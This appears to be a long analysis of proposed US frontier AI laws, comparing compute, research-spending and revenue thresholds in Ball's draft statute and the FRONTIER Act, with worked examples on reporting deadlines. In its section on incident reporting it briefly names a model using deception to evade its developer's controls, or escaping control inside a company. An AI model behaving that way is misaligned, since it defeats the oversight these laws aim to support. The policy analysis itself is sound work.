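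The question about AI-designed successors also matters much less under a spending test, because the law doesn't have to trace a model's ancestry when the company that built it is already covered. The same reasoning applies to o1-mini. OpenAI can train a small model with few operations, but its research budget covers all of its models. This is the best argument for the spending test, though it applies mainly to leading developers. A separate company whose only product resembled o1-mini could still be below both an operations threshold and a spending threshold.

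Continual learning still causes a problem when the test is company spending. If a model learns from the work it does for customers, the company has to decide how much of its running costs to count as research. Suppose a developer spends $900 million a year on research and $600 million on the computing that serves its customers. If it counts 10 percent of the computing costs as research, its total is $960 million and it is not covered. If it counts 20 percent, its total is $1.02 billion and it is covered. The total reaches the $1 billion threshold when the share is one sixth, and the sample definition has no rule for choosing that share.

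The definition also creates an allocation problem that an operations threshold does not have, because it counts only work on broad, general-purpose models. A company that uses the same data centre for advertising software and general-purpose models has to divide the bill, and could do so by chip-hours, by staff or by each project's purpose. The salaries of engineers who work on both kinds of system have to be divided too. The words "intended" and "foreseeable aim" make part of the test depend on purpose, which is harder to establish from an invoice than the amount paid.

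A spending total leaves out free inputs. A company that builds on an openly released model pays nothing for the computing that went into it, while a company that trains the same model from scratch pays the full price. The spending test would treat them differently even if their products were equally capable. Thresholds based on computing operations have a similar problem if the count leaves out open resources.

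Measuring dollars instead of operations would not make state laws consistent either. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that competing state definitions could put developers through "a dozen different playbooks", and cites Michigan's spending test as one example. Two states using the sample trigger could still divide the cost of a shared data centre differently.

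These choices are unlikely to matter for a developer that spends $5 billion a year on general-purpose models, but they matter for companies spending close to $1 billion. They are also unlikely to matter under an operations threshold when a model is ten times above it. However, a developer can keep one model below an operations threshold while its other models stay far above. It can't do that with its total budget unless it also divides up the company.

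Spending may also be easier to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the European, American and British approaches all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical way to verify them. Companies already have accountants and auditors to record what they spend. But their ordinary accounts may not list "covered" AI research separately, so someone would still have to check how the company separated it from other spending.

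### The case for staying with the model

Three weeks before the Carnegie paper appeared, the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advised against most thresholds based on the developer. Bommasani and colleagues gave two main reasons. First, small organisations can build influential and possibly risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI can look small by measures such as number of employees. Second, a large, established company in another industry could come under the law because it was trying out AI.

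The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) took a similar position. Its 2024 paper *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argued that a compute threshold already spares small companies, universities and individual researchers, because training a leading model costs millions of dollars and usually requires specialised hardware. The paper recommended using the threshold as a filter, since compute doesn't measure how harmful a model is. In its comments on the draft California report, LawAI agreed that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, were preferable for now because they best met the need for a clear, measurable and verifiable test that is related to risk.

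The objection about large companies is strong against revenue or staff numbers, which cover the whole business, but much weaker against the sample trigger. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales that spends $40 million on general-purpose models would be far below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues warned about customary company measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry. A company could still spend more than $1 billion on general-purpose models and produce nothing dangerous. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calls such over-inclusion a "compliance tax". How much it matters depends on what companies above the threshold must do.

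The objection about small companies is harder to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan treat it as a problem of proliferation, in which dangerous capabilities might spread until models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons. They reply that the leading companies would still create their own risks, such as more sophisticated deception by their models, and that society would still need rules for them. A second company-based law might cover the developers behind the frontier if there were few enough of them. If there were too many, they favour large investments in protecting critical infrastructure over restrictions on using and possessing powerful models, which they think would threaten liberty and might not work. They admit they have no very good answer to the wider problem.

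This reply justifies a law for large developers, but it assumes that frontier models will keep coming from companies with large budgets. DeepSeek's example raises the possibility that a small company could reach the frontier. The paper's own case against compute thresholds adds to this concern, because it predicts that some reinforcement learning methods will need much less computing than pretraining and suggests that AI systems may discover cheaper ways to train their successors. If these methods spread, building a dangerous model would take less money as well as fewer operations. A spending threshold would then miss a newcomer that built such a model on a small budget, though it would still cover incumbents with large ones.

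The sample definition excludes specialised models, however much they cost. A company that spent $2 billion on a model that only designs proteins or viruses would have no covered research. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests avoiding this problem by using several thresholds, any one of which would be enough to cover a developer. One would identify developers of general-purpose models, and others would apply to particular dangers such as biological design.

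The paper also considers the objection that a developer could divide its spending among several companies. It replies that courts and regulators can already treat related businesses as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. But the sample trigger refers only to "an individual or entity" and does not add up the spending of affiliates, so the developer might remain outside the law until a court or regulator decided otherwise. Ball's draft statute avoids this problem by counting affiliates from the start.

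### Using both tests

Anthropic has supported combining company and model tests. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, also from July 2025, proposed distinguishing frontier models by computing power, computing cost, test results, revenue and research spending. Its example thresholds for companies were about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending.

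Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) made this a more definite rule. The rule covers a developer if it builds models that take more than 10^25 training operations and passes either the $500 million revenue test or the $1 billion spending test. The revenue test would include developers that train models cheaply but sell them widely, which a spending test alone would miss.

This proposal's operations threshold is 10^25, a tenth of the usual American one. If a leading developer's largest model takes 2 × 10^26 operations, it is 20 times above the threshold, and disputes about how to count synthetic data or failed runs are unlikely to change the result. The threshold mainly excludes companies that spend heavily on AI without training large models. Counting still matters for developers near 10^25, but only if they also pass one of the company tests.

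Because a developer must pass both parts of the threshold, the law doesn't cover a small company with a dangerous model and little revenue. Anthropic expects that the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and says it may then make sense to add a threshold based on capabilities. That would cover the small company, but it would again require testing a model before knowing whether the law applies.

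## How would a threshold tied to audited accounts work?

Ball adapted the Carnegie paper's sample trigger for his draft statute. He kept the $1 billion figure and almost all of the definition of frontier research, but replaced the calendar year with a rolling 36-month window, dropped planned spending, added affiliates' spending and tied the figure to GAAP. He also made the deadline for newly covered developers depend on their audited financial statements. This last change can delay a framework by more than a year, and a company with no audited accounts may have no deadline at all.

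In *Be It Enacted*, the Hyperdimensional newsletter essay that introduced the draft, Ball explained why he chose research spending. He wanted separate tests for the two documents that the draft requires, because some businesses should publish only one of them. Character.AI, which makes popular companion chatbots, probably has enough users to have to publish a document on how its models should behave, but it is unlikely to spend enough on research to need a safety and security framework. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily on research but plans to release nothing until it has built "superintelligence", so a test based on users or sales would not cover it, although Ball thinks the public has an obvious interest in how it handles the risks. His essay describes the test as annual spending, but the draft's statutory text measures spending over 36 months.

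### Which spending counts

The draft counts "GAAP-recognized expenditures predominantly attributable to frontier AI research and development". These include data acquired for this research, personnel costs and contracted services, but exclude general corporate overhead that is not primarily attributable to the research. A researcher's salary and a payment to a firm that labels training data therefore count, but the head-office costs of a company that mostly sells advertising do not.

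Ball and Ramakrishnan's Carnegie definition counted work meant to enable a "model" to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. The draft refers instead to a "system", meaning one or more models together with their code, tools and other infrastructure. This change could make it harder for a company to argue that its spending falls outside the definition if its models become broadly capable only when it connects them to tools.

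The word "predominantly" partly settles how to treat a cost that serves two purposes, which the sample trigger left open. Suppose a developer runs a data centre for $500 million a year and uses it both for frontier research and for serving customers. If research takes up 55 percent of the work, the cost is predominantly attributable to research and the whole $500 million arguably counts, but at 45 percent none of it does. Over three years, the difference in counted spending is $1.5 billion.

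The draft doesn't specify what counts as a single expenditure, so a company could avoid this jump by treating each server or each month as a separate one. If the company divided the bill exactly by use, the three-year totals would be $825 million and $675 million, both below the threshold.

The definition does not mention computing. Rented computing fits easily, because a cloud contract is a contracted service, but purchased chips are less clear. If only the listed items count, chips are excluded, and a company with its own data centres could leave out one of its largest costs while a competitor that rents would have to include it. A broader reading that includes chips seems more natural, since the phrase about frontier research comes before the list and a chip bought for training is plainly attributable to that research. Even then, it is unclear from the term "GAAP-recognized" whether the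 full price counts at purchase or only each year's depreciation.

To compare the possible treatments, suppose a developer buys $600 million of chips in January of its first year, spreads their cost evenly over five years, and spends $150 million a year on staff and data.

| Treatment of the chips | Chips over 36 months | Staff and data over 36 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | $0 | $450 million | $450 million |
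| Yearly charges only | $360 million | $450 million | $810 million |
| Full price at purchase | $600 million | $450 million | $1.05 billion |

Only the last treatment brings the developer under the law.

### The rolling window and the affiliates

A developer must spend an average of about $27.8 million a month to reach $1 billion in 36 months, so one that spends $27 million every month never reaches the threshold. The test also counts only past spending, so a start-up that has raised $5 billion for a training run isn't covered until it has spent $1 billion of it.

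Because the window rolls forward, coverage can end. If the full price of the chips counts, the developer in the table reaches $1 billion at the end of August in its third year. The chip purchase drops out of the window the following January and the total falls from $1.05 billion to $450 million, so the law would have covered this developer for about five months. A company that wanted to stay at the frontier would presumably buy more chips and remain above the threshold. The draft also doesn't specify how often developers have to calculate the total.

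Ball's draft defines affiliates broadly. One company controls another if it owns at least 25 percent of the voting interests, can appoint a majority of the governing body, or otherwise has a controlling influence. Suppose an investment fund holds 30 percent of the votes in each of two AI companies, and each company spends $550 million over 36 months. Their combined spending is $1.1 billion, so both would need a framework, even if neither knows what the other spends.

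The low percentage makes it harder to divide a project among related companies. But it works poorly with a deadline based on audited accounts, because a parent company's accounts usually combine only the businesses it controls, ordinarily through a majority of the votes. The $1.1 billion may therefore not appear in any set of audited accounts.

### When the framework is due

Rolling spending determines whether the law covers a developer, but separate deadlines determine when a newly covered developer has to publish its framework. A developer that has already passed the threshold when the law takes effect has 180 days from enactment. One that passes it later has 120 days from "the date the expenditure threshold is first recognized in the developer's audited financial statements". Until its deadline, the law requires almost nothing of a covered developer in practice, because the framework is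 the only document that this threshold triggers.

Suppose a developer that has never worked on frontier AI begins spending $40 million a month on it in January 2026. Its spending reaches $1 billion at the end of January 2028. Its accounts follow the calendar year, so the 2027 accounts bring the total only to $960 million. The 2028 accounts are the first to show that it has passed the threshold. If the auditor signs them on March 31, 2029, the framework is due on July 29, 2029, about 18 months after the developer reached $1 billion.

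| Date | Event | Spending since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2027 | The 2027 accounts close | $960 million |
| January 31, 2028 | The developer reaches the threshold | $1 billion |
| December 31, 2028 | The 2028 accounts close | $1.44 billion |
| March 31, 2029 | The auditor signs the 2028 accounts | $1.56 billion |
| July 29, 2029 | The framework is due | About $1.72 billion |

The example assumes that Congress enacts the law before the developer reaches the threshold, that all spending counts in the month it occurs, and that the developer has no affiliates. It also assumes that the accounts "recognize" the threshold on the day the auditor signs them, which is not certain. Accounts recognize items such as expenses and assets, not a 36-month total of frontier AI spending, so someone would have to find the relevant costs in three years of accounts and add them up. If the clock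 instead started on December 31, 2028, the last day the accounts cover, the framework would be due on April 30, 2029, about 15 months after the developer reached the threshold.

A second developer that began the same spending one month earlier, in December 2025, would reach $1 billion at the end of December 2027. Its 2027 accounts would show this, and if its auditor signed them on March 31, 2028, its framework would be due on July 29, 2028, a year before the first developer's. If auditors sign at the end of March, a framework is due about 7 to 19 months after the developer passes the threshold, depending on when in the year that happens.

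Ball's other threshold is 25 million monthly users, and it doesn't depend on audited accounts. If a developer reaches it after enactment, its framework is due 120 days after the end of that month. If the same rule applied to spending, the first developer's framework would be due on May 30, 2028, 14 months earlier than under the audit rule.

In his essay, Ball does not explain why he treated spending differently. One possible reason is that an auditor's signature sets a definite date, so companies near the threshold don't have to recalculate their spending every month. An outside accountant will also have examined the books, whereas SB 1047 would have let developers assess their own training costs. But a law could keep this check and avoid the delay by setting the deadline from the developer's own monthly records and using the audited accounts later to correct mistakes.

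The delay would mostly affect newcomers, since developers that had spent $1 billion before enactment would face the fixed 180-day deadline. At the pace OpenAI went from o1 to o3-mini, a newcomer could train and release several generations of models in the 18 months before it had to publish a framework.

The draft's limits on state laws could make this gap more serious. For three years after enactment, states could not adopt or enforce laws that impose new duties on developing or releasing models in four areas. One of these is disclosure, including disclosure of safety assessments. A state might therefore be unable to require a framework from a newcomer before the newcomer's federal deadline. In the example, the gap is half as long as the three-year period.

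Under the audit rule, the developer with $600 million of chips would also reach its publication deadline after the law had stopped covering it. Its total falls below the threshold in January of its fourth year, its auditor signs the accounts in March, and the deadline arrives in July. The deadline applies to developers that become subject to the law, as this one did, but the draft leaves unclear whether the developer would still have to publish.

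The established developers get a smaller extension. If they intend to release a new model within 180 days of enactment, they have 120 days from the release to comply. A company that released a model on day 170 could apparently wait until day 290 to publish its framework, so it has a reason to schedule a release just before the original deadline.

### What if a company has no audited statements?

Safe Superintelligence, Ball's example of a company that the spending test should cover, is privately held, and the draft does not require developers to have their accounts audited. Investors, lenders or other laws may require a private company to have an audit, but if none do, there may be no audited statements to check against the threshold.

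Read literally, the rule would then never start the 120-day clock, so the law would cover the company because of its spending but set no date by which it had to publish. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which would enforce the law, could argue that a framework "shall be public" and that a deadline should not cancel the duty to publish. The company could reply that Congress chose a particular event to start the clock and that this event had not happened. A court might well prefer the FTC's view of the law's purpose, but it would still have to supply a date that the draft doesn't contain.

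A similar question could arise if a research laboratory belongs to a larger group and only the parent has audited statements, or if a foreign developer keeps its accounts under international standards instead of GAAP. A sensible court would ask what the developer would have recognised under GAAP, but answering that would require restating the accounts.

Drafters could fix most of this with a fallback date. For example, the law could require a framework within 120 days of the end of the financial year in which the developer reached the threshold, whether or not anyone had audited the accounts. The developer in the timing example would then have until April 30, 2029.

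### What the developer would have to publish

The framework's criteria for stopping training and for stopping deployment protect against different dangers. Withholding a release keeps the model from people who might misuse it, but it does not help if someone steals the weights or if the model evades control inside the company. To address those dangers, the developer may have to stop training before the model becomes more capable. For example, it could test saved copies during training and commit to stopping if one gives expert-level help with a biological weapon before the company can adequately protect the weights.

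A spending threshold is most useful if it takes effect before the training run it covers. But if the threshold is tied to audited accounts, a new developer could finish its first large runs before publishing any accounts.

Besides the thresholds, tests, safeguards and governance arrangements described earlier, the framework has to cover several more practical matters:

- which models and training runs it applies to, and why the developer has left out any others;
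- how far outsiders can reproduce its tests, when it will use independent evaluators, and what limits it places on their access;
- how it decides that a modified model needs new tests and safeguards;
- who authorises training runs, where the data and code come from, and who has handled them;
- when it will publish high-level assessments of the risks from its internal use of models.

The first item reduces the burden on a company that the threshold covers unnecessarily. A developer that spent $1 billion on general-purpose models that could not cause a catastrophe would still have to publish a framework, but it could exclude those models and explain why, so the framework might be short.

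The critical safety incidents that the framework must cover include the theft of unreleased weights, a loss of control that causes injury or property loss, and a model using deception to get around its developer's controls outside a test. They also include a model reaching one of the framework's danger thresholds for the first time, which could not happen at a newcomer until it had written a framework. The draft requires the framework to commit the developer to reporting incidents to outsiders, and to reporting faster when someone is in imminent danger, but it creates no separate reporting duty.

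Developers choose the stopping criteria themselves, and the draft doesn't expressly require them to follow those criteria. This reflects Ball's argument in Hyperdimensional that detailed government rules on reducing frontier risks would probably cause more problems than they solved. He preferred that developers evaluate and reduce the risks themselves and tell the public how they were doing it. But a company under pressure to release a model could abandon the criteria it had published.

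### Enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission

Violating section 5 of Ball's draft, which contains the spending test and the list of contents, would count as an unfair or deceptive practice under the FTC Act. The FTC could use its existing powers, including civil penalties and injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it). The draft sets no fines of its own, so the FTC Act would determine how much a developer might have to pay and whether the FTC could fine it for a first violation.

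The deadlines are in section 7, so a developer that published late could argue that it had not violated section 5. This is probably a weak argument because Ball also gives the FTC power to enforce the whole act, but moving the deadlines to section 5 would remove it. If a developer published stopping criteria and then ignored them, the FTC might argue that it had deceived the public. That would give the framework some binding force, though the commission would have to prove deception, not just that the developer had broken its own policy.

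Minor or technical defects would not count against a developer that had substantially complied in good faith and corrected them within 30 days of discovering them. This protection would not obviously help a company that had misread the definition and published nothing for a year.

The FTC might be able to settle some of the accounting questions by issuing rules. The draft lists three subjects for rules: how to count monthly users, when a modified model needs new tests, and what format the public documents should take. Counting spending is not on the list, but the commission can also make rules that are "necessary and appropriate" to carry out section 5. That power might allow it to decide whether purchased chips count and how to divide the cost of a shared data centre. A rule on companies without audited statements would have a weaker basis, because the deadline is in section 7 rather than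 section 5.

The FTC would have to consult two Commerce Department agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. Both seem better placed to advise on technical standards and communications policy than on accounting. The draft also does not require developers to register or report their spending, so the FTC might not know that a private company had passed the threshold without investigating.

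### Have other bills used the same wording?

A limited search in October 2026 found no introduced bill that counts a deadline from audited accounts, and none that narrows Ball's definition to computing. Such a bill may still exist, especially among the many state bills. The closest match, the FRONTIER Act, has the same threshold and window as Ball's proposal but counts the deadline for publishing a framework from when the developer qualifies.

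Other recent federal proposals use different tests. A June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. An audit-based clock would suit that test better than a spending test, because companies already report revenue in their accounts. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act has no financial threshold. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, it covers models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, the economy, or public health or safety.

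A test limited to spending on computing appeared before Ball's draft, both in an early print of the RAISE Act in the New York State Senate and among the options that Ball and Ramakrishnan offered. Limiting Ball's definition to computing would remove disputes about salaries, data purchases and overhead. The treatment of purchased chips would matter more, however, because chips would make up much of the remaining total. New York avoided that problem by using cloud prices, but those prices are not costs recorded in a developer's accounts, so a legislature that used them could no longer rely on audited statements to show when the developer had passed the threshold.

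## How does the FRONTIER Act count spending?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer adds up everything it has paid or owes for AI development and compares the total with the thresholds on the first day of each month. It does this without waiting for audited accounts, whereas a newcomer could wait for them under Ball's draft. The bill's sponsors first proposed testing only revenue.

### The revenue-only draft

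Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. Its safety rules set two revenue thresholds. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations counted as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million. The Washington Examiner reported a $500 million threshold for large frontier developers. Only large frontier developers had to publish a framework and hire an outside verifier.

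Critics soon noticed that a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell could train a frontier model and have no duties. Safe Superintelligence, which Ball had in mind when he chose research spending, would be the obvious example if it trained a frontier model.

The sponsors then moved the safety rules into a separate bill, which Obernolte introduced on July 23 as H.R. 9925. It had five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The new bill has no revenue test for its lightest duties, but for the heavier ones it keeps a revenue test and adds a spending test.

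### Which costs count, and when

The U.S. House of Representatives text counts amounts "paid or incurred" for AI development, "without regard to whether such amounts are expensed, capitalized, deducted, or amortized", so a chip bought for training counts at its full price. "Deducted" and "amortized" refer mainly to tax, where a company may deduct a cost from its income at once or amortise it by spreading the deduction over several years.

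A company incurs a cost when it becomes liable for it, which may be before or after it pays. Suppose a developer pays $300 million in December 2026 for cloud computing that it will use evenly through 2027. It would ordinarily incur the cost at $25 million a month during 2027. Either event meets the definition, and presumably the money counts once, on the earlier date. However, the spending test is only whether the developer "incurred" $1 billion of these expenditures, which leaves some room to argue for the later dates. The cost would drop out of the 36-month window all at once at the start of 2030 if it counts when paid, or gradually during that year if it counts when incurred.

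The Act counts costs attributable to AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". The list does not include running a finished model for customers, so a developer that uses the same data centre for both still has to divide its cost. Ball's draft counted a cost only if it was "predominantly" attributable to research. The Act omits that word, so the natural reading is that a company counts the research share of each cost. If research takes up 45 percent of a data centre that costs $500 million a year, $225 million would count under the Act, but arguably nothing would count under Ball's draft.

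The cost of chips is harder to divide between training and other uses because the full price counts at the start. A company that buys $2 billion of chips and expects to use 40 percent of their capacity for training would count $800 million. If it ends up using 60 percent, the correct figure would be $1.2 billion, which is above the threshold. The bill doesn't specify whether the company should correct the earlier figure or rely on its forecast. It also doesn't mention shares given to employees, which can make up much of a researcher's pay.

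The definition is also much broader than Ball's in that it covers spending on any kind of AI, not only general-purpose models. A social media company that spends $1.2 billion over three years on software for ranking posts, and $150 million on one frontier model, has passed the $1 billion threshold. Ball's draft would count only the $150 million. Under the broader definition, the company doesn't have to separate general-purpose research from its other AI work. But the spending total is then little evidence of whether a company works at the frontier, and the bill relies on the operations threshold for that. A carmaker could spend $3 billion on self-driving software and have no obligations under the bill if it never trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations.

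The bill does not expressly let officials issue rules on how to count spending. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as narrow, and it mainly covers the contents of frameworks, the licensing of outside verifiers, what counts as a modification, and increases in the thresholds. Developers would have to decide for themselves how to count spending, though a court could later overrule them.

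### The three tiers

The revenue and spending figures below cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

| Tier | Largest model trained | Gross revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | No test | No test | Reports on new models, incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety and security framework, yearly compliance audit, registration |
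| Very large frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

A company enters the lowest tier when it starts training a frontier model. It must publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the day it releases the model, covering intended uses, restrictions and the results of catastrophic-risk assessments. It must also notify the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, such as a theft of weights or a loss of control. The June draft allowed 15 days. The Secretary of Commerce could order any developer in this tier to suspend work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

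Large developers must also write, publish and follow a framework. Each year they must hire an independent auditor to check whether they have followed it, and publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. They must also send the government a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. They may not develop or operate a frontier model until they register and pay a fee.

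A developer that publishes no framework could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of delay. A company that spends $1 billion on AI over 36 months spends an average of about $910,000 a day, which is less than the maximum daily penalty.

For very large developers, the bill adds an independent verification organisation (IVO), licensed by the Commerce Department. The yearly auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate. The bill defines adequate as meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that followed a poor framework could therefore pass its audit but fail the IVO's assessment. The IVO reports to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months, and can recommend corrections. If it finds that a model poses an imminent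 catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The assessment duty begins no earlier than a year after the Commerce Department first licenses an IVO that can take on a client. If the department never licensed one, the duty would never begin. Very large developers would still need the framework and the yearly audit, because developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

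Under the bill, a large developer's framework has to cover only its frontier models. If the developer also trains a smaller model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the framework can leave that model out even if it reasons as well as the larger ones. The company-wide spending test was supposed to solve this problem, which o1-mini illustrated, but in this bill it only ensures that a company training small models alongside large ones is still subject to the law. The bill does count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total operations, so a developer cannot keep a model below 10^26 by doing more of the training after pretraining.

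### When the framework would be due

A large developer has 90 days from the date it first qualifies to publish its framework, or one year from the law's enactment if that is later. Under Ball's draft, the developer that starts spending $40 million a month in January 2026 would have until July 29, 2029. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have spent exactly $1 billion by the test date of February 1, 2028. It would qualify because the bill requires "not less than" this amount, and its framework would be due on May 1, 2028.

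This date assumes that the developer has started training a model with more than 10^26 operations, that it has earned more than $50 million, and that Congress enacted the law by May 1, 2027. Suppose instead that its first product goes on sale in June 2028 and brings in $10 million a month. By the end of October the developer has earned exactly $50 million, but revenue has to exceed that figure, so it doesn't qualify until December 1.

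| Rule | Developer becomes covered | Framework due |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's draft, with audited accounts signed in March | End of January 2028 | July 29, 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act, revenue already above $50 million | February 1, 2028 | May 1, 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, first sales in June 2028 | December 1, 2028 | March 1, 2029 |

In the last case, the framework comes nine months after the product. The revenue test thus restores most of the delay that the monthly spending test removed.

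The operations test can also set the deadline. A company that has already passed both money tests has 90 days from the start of its first frontier training run to publish its framework. At the speed assumed earlier, ten thousand chips take about four months to perform 10^26 operations, so the company would have to publish while the model was still in training. SB 1047 was safer in this respect because it required a protocol before training began. Still, 90 days is much shorter than the wait under Ball's draft.

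The first compliance audit would be of limited use because the deadlines for hiring the auditor and publishing the framework fall on the same day, when there may be little compliance to check.

Coverage can also end quickly, as it can in Ball's draft. The developer with $600 million of chips would qualify on September 1 of its third year if it passed the other two tests, and its framework would be due on November 30. It would stop being a large developer on February 1, when the chip purchase drops out of the window, but by then it would have published a framework.

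### A laboratory with no revenue

The introduced bill only partly fixes the gap in the June draft. A laboratory that has spent $3 billion and sold nothing is now a frontier developer if it has started training a large enough model. It still isn't a large frontier developer, because it has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to become one. It therefore doesn't need a framework, an audit or registration.

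The remaining duties may also require little. A developer must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to outsiders, so a laboratory that plans no release until it has built "superintelligence" could go years without publishing one. If it did release a model, its report would have to include risk assessments carried out under a framework it would not have. The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use are also required only from the second tier. Until a release, the laboratory's main duty would be to report critical safety incidents confidentially to the government.

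It's hard to see which companies the $50 million revenue test is meant to exempt. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford to write a framework, and most such companies have other businesses that bring in far more than $50 million. The test counts all revenue, including revenue from affiliates and from outside AI. It therefore exempts hardly anyone except well-funded laboratories that haven't begun to sell, which are the companies a spending test is best suited to cover.

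Such a laboratory might still pass the revenue test, because the bill doesn't define gross revenues. A laboratory that keeps $1 billion in the bank at 4 percent interest earns $120 million over three years, and the government could argue that this is revenue. The laboratory would reply that companies normally report interest separately from revenue, which is the stronger argument under ordinary accounting.

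Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, raises the same problem with the top tier. He calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, but points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything and never need an IVO. He proposes counting a developer as very large if it passes either the revenue test or the spending test.

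That would cover the research company, but also some unlikely companies. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in yearly sales that trained one frontier model for $150 million would become a very large frontier developer, because its grocery sales count as revenue. Deleting the revenue test from both upper tiers would avoid this. The research company would need an IVO because of its spending, and the supermarket would stay in the lowest tier. If legislators also wanted to reach developers that train cheaply and sell widely, they could add an alternative test limited to revenue from AI, as Anthropic proposed.

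### Spending on security and evaluation

Since spending on security and evaluation counts towards the total, the Act can cover a careful developer before a careless one. Suppose two developers each spend $960 million over 36 months on building models, but only one spends another $40 million on protecting its weights and testing for dangerous capabilities. If both pass the operations and revenue tests, only the developer that spent the extra $40 million has to publish a framework.

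Counting testing and security costs might tempt a company just below $1 billion to postpone some testing, but leaving them out could easily be worse. Training clusters also run evaluations, and the engineers who build a model often test it too, so a developer that wanted to stay below the threshold would have a reason to label as much of its work as possible "safety". Ball's draft has a milder version of this problem because it doesn't mention security or evaluation, so a company has to decide whether they count as research. The incentive to delay testing disappears for a company far above the threshold, and a company that expects to grow past it gains only a few months by cutting its security budget.

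### Thresholds that can only rise

The bill gives the power to change its thresholds to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who may increase the operations, revenue and spending thresholds but may not lower any of them. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years and publish the conclusion. An increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule appears. (The relevant clauses cite lettered subsections of a section that has only numbered paragraphs, but the letters and numbers correspond, so the meaning is clear enough.)

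When setting the thresholds, the Under Secretary must consider inflation, changes in the cost of building models, and advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. Inflation is a reason to raise a dollar figure. Greater efficiency can be a reason to raise or lower a threshold, as the California committee that analysed SB 1047 recognised. Suppose a dangerous capability takes a $1 billion research programme to develop in 2027, and the cost halves every year. By 2029 the programme would cost $250 million, and a developer that spent only this much would not be required to have a framework. The Under Secretary could publish a finding that the threshold was too high but could not lower it.

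The limit matters more for the operations threshold, because a developer that never passes 10^26 is outside all three tiers. King criticizes the bill for this, and wants the Under Secretary at least to be able to raise or lower the operations threshold. He would prefer that the bill also cover any foundation model that scores high enough on benchmarks chosen by the Commerce Department. SB 1047's early performance test would have covered more and more small developers. King's proposal partly avoids this problem because his benchmarks would have to indicate a potential for catastrophe, not just general ability.

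The limit may be partly meant to assure smaller companies that an official cannot impose the duties on them without a vote in Congress. That reason is weaker once an official has raised a threshold. If one Under Secretary raised the spending threshold to $3 billion and that proved to be a mistake, the next could not restore it to $1 billion, even though Congress had approved that figure.

### Supporters, critics and state law

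The sponsors defend the thresholds mainly as a way to avoid regulating most companies. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said the bill concerned only "the handful of companies" building the most advanced AI, as Ripon Advance reported. King also likes the tiers, because checking that a company follows its framework takes much less work than judging whether the framework is good enough, and only the largest developers have to pay for both. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had called the June draft "net-negative as written", describing the new bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Bullock's praise is for the bill as a whole, not its dollar figures.

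Obligations under the FRONTIER Act would depend on how much computing went into a system and on how much money the company had spent and earned. Some descriptions of the bill make these thresholds sound more precise than they are. For example, Saxena (2026) wrote in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that obligations would depend on what a system can do.

Most of the opposition to the bill has been about its limits on state law, which also affect how much the thresholds matter. The introduced bill would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. For this purpose, a developer is nearly anyone who builds or owns an AI model, regardless of size. A new state law therefore could not require a framework from the laboratory with no revenue, or from a company that had spent $900 million, even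 though federal law would not require one either.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected to a three-year ban on state rules because "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The three-year limit comes from the June draft. The ban in the introduced bill has no end date, so his objection applies more strongly to it.

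Trahan has since proposed to change this part. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that on November 19 she released a summary of a revised bill that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. A state might then be able to cover developers below the federal thresholds. The revised text was still not public on November 29, and press accounts mention no change to the thresholds.

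### Where the bill stands

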